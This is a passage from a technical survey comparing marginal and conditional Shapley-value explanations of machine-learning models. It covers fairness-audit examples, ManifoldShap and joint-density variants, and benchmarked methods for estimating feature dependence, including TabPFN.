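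### A census model that does not read sex

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then made a second version whose output did not respond to the sex input. Both models were 85% accurate, and they made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value of sex was zero for the altered model, while the conditional values were similar for both models. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute.

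The marginal value correctly describes the altered model's formula, since changing a person's recorded sex while holding everything else fixed doesn't change the prediction. But the model can still give men and women different predictions on average, because other features carry information about sex.

The conditional value also can't show whether a model has reconstructed sex from other features or merely uses features related to it, such as occupation, because it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. The 98.5% agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a dataset of about 49,000 people, over 700 predictions could still have changed, and these could be concentrated in one group.

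*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) measures a problem with conditional Shapley values and another with marginal ones in a simulation. The model returned $x_1$ and did not use $x_2$, which had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$. The conditional version ranked $x_2$ first for more than 30% of data points, while the marginal version never did. The researchers then changed the model only outside a region containing about 99.9% of the data. The model's measured error on the data stayed at zero, but the marginal version now ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the points.

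They propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which uses marginal draws but discards spliced points outside a chosen region $Z$ where real data are common:

$$v(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\mid (x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\right]$$

ManifoldShap ranked $x_2$ first for 4% of points with the original model and about 10% with the changed one. These results depend on the region chosen. A larger region brings the values closer to the ordinary marginal ones but includes more spliced points on which the model is unreliable.

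### What a zero can tell an auditor

Features that the model doesn't use always get a marginal value of zero, but a feature it does use can get zero too. In marginal SAGE, this can happen because gains and losses cancel. For example, in the model $x_1 - 1.25x_2$, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, the formula from the previous section gives $x_1$ a share of $1 - 0.8\times1.25 = 0$.

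Mean absolute SHAP avoids cancellation between data points, but not between coalitions. Suppose two features are always equal, either both 1 or both −1 with equal probability, and the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \tfrac12(1-x_1x_2)$$

The marginal local value of $x_1$ is zero at both real data points, yet changing $x_1$ alone at either point raises the output by 1. An auditor who finds a value of zero should therefore also vary the feature directly in real cases and check whether the predictions change.

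Even this check uses artificial inputs, so it can fail if a model behaves differently on them. Taufiq and colleagues used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida to test a classifier that relied only on race for realistic inputs and behaved differently on other inputs. In the marginal version, race came first for fewer people than the columns that the classifier did not use on realistic inputs. The same happened in the conditional version, because those columns were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked any of those columns first.

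A zero in the conditional version supports a stronger conclusion. Shapley effects average contributions that are never negative, so a share of exactly zero means every contribution is zero. If sex has a Shapley effect of zero, the average prediction is the same for men and women, both overall and among people who share any set of other feature values. In practice, an auditor can only estimate this effect, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the conditional distributions fit the data.

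A marginal Shapley value of zero doesn't show that groups receive the same predictions, even when the model doesn't use the feature. An auditor who wants to know whether men and women receive different predictions can compare their predictions directly. This requires a record of each person's sex, but no artificial data points that combine feature values from different people.

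## What speaks for breaking the dependence on purpose?

To find out how a model responds to each of its inputs, one has to change some inputs and leave the others alone, which breaks the dependence between them. The marginal version is the right quantity for this purpose, and modelling the dependence makes the explanation worse. Spliced points are still a problem for anyone who wants to describe how the model behaves on real data.

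### Setting an input by hand

Janzing and colleagues give the main argument for deliberately breaking the dependence between features. They distinguish a real feature, such as a person's income, from the corresponding input, the number someone enters into the model. The two are normally equal, but anyone with access to the model can enter a different number.

Suppose we overwrite the inputs in $S$ with the values $x_S$ and leave the other inputs as they come from real cases. A person's income may affect their debts, but editing the income field doesn't change the debt field. The other inputs therefore keep their ordinary joint distribution. The average output is then the marginal value function:

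$$E\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right] = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The $do$ notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and means that we set the values instead of observing them. In the model $2x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, the average output is 1.6 among cases where we observe $x_2 = 1$. If we set $x_2$ to 1 in every case, the average output stays at 0.

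The derivation requires no knowledge of what causes what in the real world, only that the inputs determine the output. For the same reason, the result is a causal effect within the computer. It shows how the predicted risk of default responds to the income field, and not how a higher income would affect a person's actual risk. (Methods that use causal relations among the real features come up in a later section.)

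Lundberg and Lee presented marginal averages as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues argue instead that the software was computing the right quantity and that the theory behind it was wrong. They wrote their paper partly to discourage researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

The experiments add little to the argument. They compared marginal and conditional Shapley values for linear models, some with simulated normal features and others with smartphone sensor data, against a benchmark treated as the correct answer. The marginal values were much closer to it. But the benchmark for each feature was its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so someone who prefers conditional values would not accept it.

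The causal argument is about the model's output, so it applies directly to marginal local values and to summaries of them such as mean absolute SHAP. It applies less well to marginal SAGE, which compares the model's average output after an intervention with outcomes from real cases, where there was no intervention and the features are still dependent.

### Should an unused feature get zero?

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position through axioms. Under Shapley's dummy axiom, a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. They state a stronger axiom about the model itself, which requires that a feature get zero if changing it never changes $f$, whatever the values of the other features. The marginal version satisfies this axiom, but the conditional version does not.

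Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the violation with data on 442 diabetes patients. A linear regression predicted disease progression from ten features, using a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The trained model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but the conditional calculation also gave credit to the other seven features. They worry that in fairness audits, such credit could suggest that a model responds to a feature its developers deliberately left out.

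The size of the credit in this example is unreliable because the conditional averages were estimated from matching patients. When every value is unique, each patient matches only themselves, and all ten features get equal shares. To avoid this, patients were counted as matching if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, but the shares changed with the width used. A better estimate would remove this sensitivity but not the violation.

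Whether it is a fault to credit a feature the model does not use depends on what one wants to know. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues describe the opposing view of Adler and colleagues (2018) that indirect influence is worth measuring. In redlining, for example, lenders use neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A model can do this without having race as an input, and a measure that gives race zero credit would not show the connection.

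Frye and colleagues make a deeper objection, that whether a feature is "unused" depends on the model's formula and not on its behaviour on real data. When the other features determine $x_1$ exactly, a model that uses $x_1$ can be rewritten without it and still make the same predictions for every real case. The stronger dummy axiom requires a share of zero for $x_1$ in the rewritten model but not in the original. Treating the two differently is reasonable if a model is a function defined for every possible input, but arbitrary if only its behaviour on real cases matters.

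The marginal version also violates the symmetry axiom when the axiom is stated about the model. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If $x_1$ is 2 half the time and $x_2$ is 2 in 90% of cases, their shares at the point (2, 2) are 0.5 and 0.1, even though the model treats them identically. The conditional version gives the same shares because the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the shares are sensible, since a value further from its average explains more of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.

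Sundararajan and Najmi's solution, Baseline Shapley, replaces withheld features with the values of one fixed reference point. At (2, 2) with the reference (1, 1), each feature gets a share of 1. The method satisfies both axioms in their stronger form, but its explanation depends on the reference, as the first section showed.

### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues argue that whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data" depends on the application, and they support this with three examples.

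In the mortality model from an earlier section, conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index although the model did not use it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through others that are correlated with it. They also note that simpler methods, such as checking the correlations directly, can find such features.

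The second example used a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether borrowers would default. It simulated each applicant changing up to ten features to their average values, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when features were ranked by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones.

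The marginal ranking was almost certain to do better in this comparison, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. A feature's marginal share is therefore exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when that feature moves to its average. The conditional ranking uses some of the ten changes on features that matter less to the formula or not at all. The experiment illustrates what the marginal values mean, but it is not independent evidence that they help applicants. Real applicants can't change one field at a time, since paying off a debt may also change their savings and their number of open accounts.

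With a curved model, even the direction can be misleading. Kumar and colleagues give the example

$$f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$$

with one standard normal feature. The average output is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. This person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the score further, but 2 is already the maximum and any change lowers it. The two versions are identical here because there is only one feature.

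The third example favours the conditional version. Chen and colleagues took real gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They trained a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value. At every position in the ranking, the conditional version found more of the 40 genes than the marginal version.

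Suppose a response is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal measurements of two genes with correlation 0.9. If Lasso keeps only the first gene, the fitted model is approximately $1.9x_1$. The marginal Shapley values of $x_2$ are then zero, while its conditional Shapley values have a mean absolute value of 0.68, compared with 0.95 for $x_1$. A researcher using the conditional ranking would test both genes.

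But if the response were $1.9x_1$ plus noise, the fitted model would be the same, and $x_2$ would still get 0.68. Conditional values can give credit to a gene that Lasso dropped, but they can't distinguish a gene that has an effect from one that is only correlated with such a gene. They helped in this experiment because spreading the credit added more of the right genes than it displaced.

Chen and colleagues also found a faster way to get a similar benefit. An elastic net is a regression that tends to keep correlated features together and spread the coefficients among them. Marginal values for an elastic net recovered more of the causal genes than marginal values for Lasso, and the researchers describe the result as about as good as conditional values for Lasso. Training the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. They do not know whether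 this holds for nonlinear models.

They conclude that explanations should be true to the model in most applications, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself. Scientific discovery is the exception, since many models may fit the same data equally well and the researcher isn't interested specifically in the one that training produced.

### What retraining shows

The drug-use experiment of Frye and colleagues, described in the section on global measures, is better evidence that conditional values describe the data. In that experiment, the conditional values of one random forest matched values from 1,024 forests retrained on subsets of the features.

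This is a meaningful check because a forest trained on a subset never receives the withheld features, so nobody has to decide how to fill them in. Its accuracy reflects how well the known features predict the outcome, including through their correlation with the withheld ones. In the two-feature example, if the outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise and the correlation is 0.8, a regression trained on $x_2$ alone learns to predict $1.6x_2$. The conditional average of the full model is also $1.6x_2$, while the marginal average is 0. Conditional averaging gives the best prediction for every subset only if the full model is optimal (see the section on global measures), so how closely it matches retraining depends on the quality of the model. If a model has learned a false relationship, its conditional values include the error, but retraining on each subset may not reproduce it. In the drug-use data, the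 original forest was evidently accurate enough for the two calculations to agree.

TreeSHAP failed the same check. Its values for the forest roughly followed the marginal ones, with extra credit for the most predictive feature. Frye and colleagues attribute this extra credit to trees splitting on that feature first, which fits the dependence on split order described earlier.

None of this contradicts Janzing and colleagues. The retrained forests are 1,024 different models, and someone who wants to know how one particular model responds to its inputs has no reason to care about the others. The conditional values also only show that a feature helps to predict the outcome. Knowing that a person has used ecstasy may help to predict LSD use even if neither causes the other.

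### Two compromises

ManifoldShap, the method of Taufiq and colleagues from the previous section, still sets inputs by hand but discards spliced points outside a region $Z$ where real data are common. In practice, one can train a classifier to recognise realistic points, then average the model's output over only the marginal draws it accepts. Changing the model outside $Z$ does not affect the Shapley values.

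Restricting the values to realistic points violates the stronger dummy axiom. Take the earlier example of two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the first. The only realistic points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). When we set $x_2$ to 1, the restriction allows only $x_1 = 1$, so $x_2$ determines the output. At (1, 1) each feature gets 1/4, as in the conditional version.

ManifoldShap is guaranteed to give unused features zero credit if each feature's permitted range in the chosen region doesn't depend on the other features, as in a rectangle. But if a rectangle contains two data points, it also contains every splice of them. A rectangle that contains all the data therefore excludes no spliced points, and ManifoldShap becomes the marginal version. To exclude unrealistic combinations, the region has to reflect the dependence between the features, and ManifoldShap can then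 give credit to an unused feature because of that dependence.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the point at which they run it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Here $x'$ is a reference point that supplies the withheld values, and a variant averages over many reference points. An unrealistic combination of values has a density near zero, so the model's output there gets almost no weight. Estimating the joint density is also easier than estimating a separate conditional distribution for every coalition. Yeh and colleagues estimate it with a classifier trained to distinguish real data from artificial points.

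They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a certain list of axioms. Most of these adapt Shapley's axioms to take both the model and the density into account, and another requires robustness. Suppose two models differ so little that

$$|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\varepsilon$$

at every point, which still allows large differences where the density is low. Then the value of every coalition may change by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. The conditional version fails this test because it divides by the density of the known values. If the known values are themselves rare, every way of completing them has a low joint density, but the average still gives those points full weight.

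This seems to conflict with the previous section's guarantee that conditional values change no more than the predictions do. But that guarantee compares root mean square changes over real data, whereas Yeh and colleagues' condition limits the difference at each point but not the total over many rare points.

They also tried to hide a neural network's use of sex in census data by altering the network to respond to sex in the opposite direction on unrealistic inputs. Its predictions stayed the same for over 99% of test cases. The marginal value of sex became negative, the conditional values fell by more than half, and the joint-density value fell only slightly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conditional version, because the researchers altered the surrogate model that computes the explanation for one of the two conditional methods, and the other method relied on an estimated density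 that may have given unrealistic points too much weight.

Robustness is expensive here, because the shares no longer describe the model alone. Taufiq and colleagues show this with two independent standard normal features and the model

$$f(x_1,x_2) = e^{x_1^2/2}$$

The density contains the factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which cancels the model. The product depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets a share of zero although it is the only feature the model uses. Even a model that always returns 1, and so ignores every feature, generally gets nonzero joint-density shares, because those shares are differences in density.

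Yeh and colleagues found the same thing in an experiment on photographs. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, the product of the model's output and the density fell fastest with the joint-density ranking, but the output itself fell faster with the ranking from a fixed reference image.

| Version | Does an unused feature always get zero? | What the local shares add up to | Do outputs at impossible points matter? |
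|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | yes | prediction minus average prediction | yes |
| Conditional | no | prediction minus average prediction | no |
| ManifoldShap | no, unless the region's shape guarantees it | prediction minus average prediction within the region | only if the region includes them |
| Joint density | no | difference in output times density between the point and the reference | no |

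ManifoldShap is the better compromise for explaining a model, since its shares are at least in the units of the prediction and add up to a difference between predictions. But its users have to choose and report the region, and two reasonable regions can give different rankings.

### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a "catch-22" and doubt that Shapley values are a good general measure of feature importance. The marginal version runs the model on inputs unlike its training data, while the conditional version requires extra modelling of how the features depend on each other and gives results that change with which features are included.

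Their example of the latter problem is a dataset in which one feature is an exact copy of another. For the model $2x_1$, with a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the conditional version gives $x_1$ 68% of the output's variance. If a copy of $x_2$ is added, the share of $x_1$ falls to 57%, even though the model still uses only $x_1$ and the copy adds no information. The share falls because $x_1$ comes first in half the orderings of two features but only a third of the orderings of three, so it more often joins when much of its information is already known. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers, depending on whether a perfect stand-in for a sensitive feature counts as a separate feature.

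Some objections to Shapley value explanations apply even when the features are independent. If a model multiplies several independent features with mean zero, every coalition except the full one has an expected output of zero, so the features always get equal shares. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (10, 1, 0.1), each feature gets 1/3. In one study, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

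*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some yes-or-no models, irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. The paper calls a feature relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one irreducible rule for that prediction. An irreducible rule is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, but would no longer do so if any value were dropped.

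The model from the first section, which returns 1 if either of two features is 1, shows how an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value. At (1, 0), the first feature guarantees the output by itself, so the second is irrelevant. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are 3/8 and −1/8. The second value is negative because, when the first feature is unknown, an output of 1 is less likely if the second feature is 0. This is informative about the model in general, but it has no bearing on whether the output at (1, 0) could have been different.

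Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two versions is not a flaw, because each is meaningful for its own purpose. Yeh and colleagues reply that a third value function can avoid the problems of both. The first reply is a convincing answer to the catch-22, because an analyst who knows what an explanation is for can usually choose between the versions. Neither reply deals with the equal shares in products or with users who misread the results.

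### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree, partly because they work on different problems. Olsen and Christensen, who develop faster ways to estimate conditional values, follow Lundberg and Lee's definition and leave out the marginal version. Borgonovo and colleagues also want importance measures to avoid unrealistic inputs.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that a feature should get zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once we know all the other features. Conditional SAGE violates this criterion, which does not depend on the model's formula. In their simulation, two normal features had a correlation of 0.6 and only one affected the outcome, but the other also received importance. Its exact conditional share is 18%. They warn that such credit can produce false discoveries in science, where Chen and colleagues recommend conditional values.

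The disagreement is about what counts as a discovery. Chen and colleagues wanted candidate genes for further testing, so missing a real one was a serious error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues want the smallest set of features that contains all the information about the outcome, so they count any unnecessary feature as an error. Marginal SAGE doesn't fully satisfy their axiom either, because gains and losses can cancel. In the earlier example $x_1 - 1.25x_2$, it gives $x_1$ a value of zero even though $x_1$ is needed for an exact prediction.

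Some researchers don't regard every effect of correlation as a distortion. For example, floor area and number of rooms overlap as predictors of a house's price. Someone who wants to know what each feature adds beyond the other may want to reduce the importance of both, while someone who only wants useful predictors may not.

Sarpong and Commey argue in their 2026 survey that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that the question of which of two explanations is correct usually comes down to which axioms one prefers. They want studies to report the value function along with the results. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world. That warning is compatible with the argument of Janzing and colleagues, who claim only that the step from the model's inputs to its output is causal.

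## How can the dependence between features be estimated?

Computing conditional Shapley values requires the model's average output among cases that share the known feature values. There are two ways to estimate this average. The first is to estimate how the withheld features are distributed given the known ones, draw values from that distribution, run the model on the completed inputs and average the outputs. The second is to train a regression to predict the model's output from the known features alone, without estimating the distribution.

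In the SAGE algorithm, a sampler replaces only the marginal draws. A regression replaces both the draws and the averaging, so a pass on the bank data takes about 16 evaluations of the regression instead of 8,200 evaluations of the model.

### Sampling the withheld features

The simplest sampler uses training rows that resemble the point. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended KernelSHAP to dependent features, and one of their methods works this way. It measures each training row's distance $D$ from the point on the known features and turns it into a weight:

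$$w = e^{-D^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

One method weights each row of data by how close it is to the point being explained, measured on the features whose values are known. The width $\sigma$ sets how close a row must be to get a substantial weight. The method keeps the rows with the largest weights until they hold, say, 95% of the total. It then combines the point's known values with each kept row's values for the withheld features, runs the model on each combination and takes the weighted average of the outputs. This method needs no training, but the distance applies only to continuous features, and when many features are known, few rows are close on all of them.

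A second method assumes that the features are jointly normal. Its only preparation is to compute the means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training data. Given the known values, the withheld features are then also normal, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

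The first expression extends the two-feature formula in the first section. With a correlation of 0.8 and $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. The same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ apply to every coalition.

Many features, such as income, are too skewed for the Gaussian method. A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence. It converts each value to its rank, then the rank to the matching value of a standard normal variable, so an income above 84% of the others becomes about 1. It draws the withheld features on this scale and converts them back. Gnasso also models the dependence between continuous features with a copula. Neither the Gaussian method nor the Gaussian copula can detect the relationship $x_2 = x_1^2$ from an earlier section, because the correlation is zero before and after the conversion.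 Both methods then reduce to marginal draws.

Conditional inference trees don't assume a particular shape for the features' joint distribution. For each coalition, a tree splits the training rows on the known features so that rows in the same leaf have similar withheld values. It makes a split only if a statistical test finds significant dependence between the known and withheld features. To fill in a point, one finds its leaf and draws the withheld values from the rows there. The method handles both categorical and numerical features, but it needs a separate tree for each of the $2^d-2$ coalitions that are neither empty nor full. When features are independent, the tests usually find no significant dependence, so the tree stays a single leaf and the values are drawn from the marginal distribution.

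Adversarial random forests need only one model for all coalitions. A forest is trained to distinguish real rows from artificial ones, and new artificial rows are then made by mixing values within its leaves. These two steps repeat until the forest can no longer distinguish the rows. The features are then roughly independent within each leaf, so the sampler can pick a leaf that fits the known values and draw each withheld feature from it separately. Burk and colleagues offer this sampler for mixed data and note that it takes more time and memory than the Gaussian sampler.

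A variational autoencoder has two neural networks, an encoder that compresses a row into a few hidden numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the row from them. Frye and colleagues add a second encoder that receives only the known features, and train it to produce the same distribution of hidden numbers as the first encoder does from the whole row. To fill in the unknown features, one draws hidden numbers from the second encoder's distribution and passes them through the decoder. One trained system handles every coalition, but someone has to choose its size, its learning rate and how many hidden numbers it uses.

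Sometimes part of the dependence is known exactly, for instance when one column is calculated from another. *RelShap* (2026) fills in a withheld feature exactly if a known feature determines it, and uses marginal draws otherwise. In a linear model where $x_1$ determines $x_2$, this moves half of the marginal share of $x_2$ to $x_1$. When only $x_2$ is known, $x_1$ still gets its ordinary mean, so the result mixes the marginal and conditional versions.

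### Predicting the output directly

Suppose we know $x_S$ and must guess the model's output with a single number $c$. Write $v = E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ for the conditional value and split the error of the guess into $(f(X)-v)+(v-c)$. When we square this and average over cases that share the known values, the cross term vanishes, because $f(X)-v$ averages to zero. What remains is

$$E\left[(f(X)-c)^2\mid X_S=x_S\right] = \mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S) + (v-c)^2$$

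The guess $c$ affects only the last term, which is smallest when $c=v$. A regression trained to minimise squared error therefore estimates the conditional value function without first estimating how the features are distributed. For the model $2x_1$ and a correlation of 0.8, regressing the output on $x_2$ gives $1.6x_2$, the conditional value found earlier.

The regression has to predict the model's output, not the true outcome. In the earlier example of a model that had learned something false, $f=2x_1+x_2$, regressing the output on $x_2$ gives $x_2$, whereas regressing the outcome on $x_2$, as SPVIM does, gives 0. Predicting the output doesn't require outcomes, so the regression can also be trained on unlabelled rows.

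One can train a separate regression for each coalition, which lets each regression fit its own set of features but again requires $2^d-2$ models. The alternative is a surrogate model, a single regression for all coalitions. Most regressions need inputs of fixed length, so one sets the withheld features to zero and adds, for each feature, an indicator of whether it is withheld. The indicators let the regression distinguish a real zero from a withheld value.

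In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) train surrogates on every row under every coalition. With this method, 1,000 rows become 254,000 training examples with 8 features and more than 65 million with 16. With a neural network, one can avoid this expansion by drawing a random coalition each time the network processes a row, as Frye and colleagues did.

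### What the methods cost

Olsen and colleagues timed the methods on a laptop. Each method explained 250 predictions of a nonlinear model with 8 features after training on 1,000 rows.

| Method | Can use categories? | Models to fit | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby rows | not directly | none | 9 minutes |
| Gaussian | not directly | one | 37 minutes |
| Gaussian copula | not directly | one | 41 minutes |
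| Conditional inference trees | yes | 254 | 14 minutes |
| Variational autoencoder | yes | one | 39 minutes |
| Separate regressions | depends on the regression | 254 | half a second to 59 minutes |
| One surrogate | depends on the regression | one | 3 seconds to 14 hours |

With 250 draws for each coalition and prediction, a sampler runs the model about 15.9 million times. These runs took up nearly all of the Gaussian method's 37 minutes because this model was slow. Running a linear model that many times takes about three seconds. The methods based on nearby rows and on trees were faster than the other samplers because they draw the same rows repeatedly and can reuse the model's outputs.

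Most of the computing time for a regression goes into training. The most accurate one in this test took 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 predictions in half a second, whereas the Gaussian method needed about nine seconds per prediction. However, a regression has to be retrained for each model, while a fitted sampler works for any model trained on the same data.

### Scoring estimators without the true values

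With real data nobody knows the true conditional values, but the equation above still allows a comparison. Let $g$ be any estimate of the conditional value function for a coalition $S$, from a sampler or a regression. Averaging the equation over the data gives

$$E\left[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\right] = E\left[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\right] + E\left[(v(X_S)-g(X_S))^2\right]$$

where $v(X_S)$ is the true conditional value. The left side requires only the model's outputs and the estimates. The first term on the right is the same for every estimator, so the difference between two scores is exactly the difference between their mean squared errors.

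That term also keeps a perfect estimator from scoring zero. Two people with the same $x_2$ can have different values of $x_1$ and so different predictions, and no function of $x_2$ can match both. In the example of $2x_1$, the lowest possible score is 1.44 when only $x_2$ is known. The marginal estimate, 0, scores 4, and the excess of 2.56 is its squared error. Frye and colleagues average the score over coalitions, using the weights from the Shapley formula, and over the classes that a classifier can predict.

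| Data | Marginal | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could estimate the lowest possible score from matching rows. Relative to that minimum, the autoencoder removed half of the marginal estimate's error and the surrogate removed 97%. For the abalone data, the surrogate's squared error is 0.0093 lower than the autoencoder's, but its remaining error is unknown. The surrogate had an advantage because it trained on the quantity that the score measures. It also varied less between training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations.

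The score is valid only on rows that the estimator has not used. An estimator that matches a point to its own row returns $f(x)$ exactly, so it would score 0, which looks perfect, without having estimated the dependence at all. The score also can't be used to choose between the marginal and conditional versions, because it measures distance from the conditional one.

### Simulations with known answers

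Olsen and colleagues simulated eight normally distributed features so that they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. The correlation between features $i$ and $j$ was $\rho^{|i-j|}$, with $\rho$ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The models ranged from a plain linear regression to one with cosines and interactions.

When features were dependent, methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution were usually the most accurate, as expected, because the assumption was true. The best regression was usually the one that resembled the model. Separate linear regressions did best for the linear model without interactions, but did poorly when it had interactions. For the curved models with interactions, the best regression was projection pursuit, which adds up flexible functions of weighted sums of the features.

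Olsen and Christensen repeated the hardest kind of these simulations with TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. Its developers trained it on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a whole training set and the new cases as input, and returns predictions without further training. This makes separate regressions practical with a large neural network, because each coalition only requires running TabPFN on different columns. The simulations again used eight features, the same four correlation settings, 1,000 training rows and 250 predictions to explain.

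TabPFN was the most accurate regression model, both as a separate regression and as a surrogate. Methods that assumed normality were still more accurate than TabPFN on normal data, but they got much worse when the data were skewed. Samplers based on trees and autoencoders did well at $\rho=0$ and 0.3, but TabPFN was close to them by 0.3 and more accurate at 0.5 and 0.9. The conclusions were similar with 100 or 5,000 training rows. TabPFN did worse when the model being explained was a random forest, whose predictions change in jumps rather than smoothly.

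By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions from slightly altered inputs. Using only one prediction cut the total time on a graphics processor from 210 to 64 seconds, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

TabPFN failed as a surrogate when the researchers marked features as missing only in the cases to predict. They suspect that its synthetic training data rarely included columns with every value missing. Removing features from the training rows as well worked much better, especially with a separate set of rows for each coalition size. This slowed predictions, because TabPFN then had up to 50,000 rows to process.

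### TabPFN on real data

Olsen and Christensen also used four real datasets, one of them in two forms, with the same models and data splits as the 2023 comparison. They scored the methods with the squared error above, giving every coalition equal weight. Their abalone scores cannot be compared with those of Frye and colleagues, who weighted coalitions differently and explained a classifier.

| Data | Features | Model explained | Marginal | Best method without TabPFN | TabPFN, separate |
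|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | projection pursuit | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | projection pursuit | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | partial least squares | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income | 14 | boosted trees | 0.041 | about 0.027 | 0.029 |

The abalone features have an average correlation of 0.89, and almost any method that models this dependence beats ignoring it. TabPFN improved on the best earlier method by about 3%. On the full abalone data it took 4 minutes, while the autoencoder took 12 hours, although the autoencoder ran on an ordinary processor. On the diabetes data, separate linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds, almost as good as TabPFN's 0.125 after 12 minutes. The model being explained there was partial least squares, which is linear, so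 a linear regression already has the right form.

Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regressions on the last two datasets. That is fair for the census data, where TabPFN took three days and a tree-based alternative took 35 days. With one prediction instead of eight, TabPFN took about 11 hours and scored almost the same. But the description is too favorable to TabPFN on the wine data, where separate random forests reduced the marginal score by 0.074 and the best version of TabPFN reduced it by only 0.016. An older version of TabPFN did no better than assuming independence.

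### From local values to global ones

These comparisons all concern local values, so they are only indirect evidence about global ones. Mean absolute SHAP takes absolute values before averaging, so errors in the local values don't cancel even if they average to zero. For example, any noise in the estimates gives a positive importance to a feature whose true local values are all zero.

For SAGE with squared loss and the model's own output as the outcome, the connection is exact. Using an estimate $g$ in place of the true conditional value gives

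$$\hat v(S) = v(S) - E\left[(v(X_S)-g(X_S))^2\right]$$

so the estimator's squared error lowers the coalition's value by the same amount. If the error is equal for every coalition except the empty and full ones, which have none, it cancels from the shares entirely. What distorts the shares is error that differs between coalitions. In the model $2x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, assuming independence causes no error when only $x_1$ is known and an error of 2.56 when only $x_2$ is known. Half of that moves from $x_2$ to $x_1$, which turns the conditional shares of (2.72, 1.28) into the marginal (4, 0). An average score over coalitions can't reveal such an imbalance.

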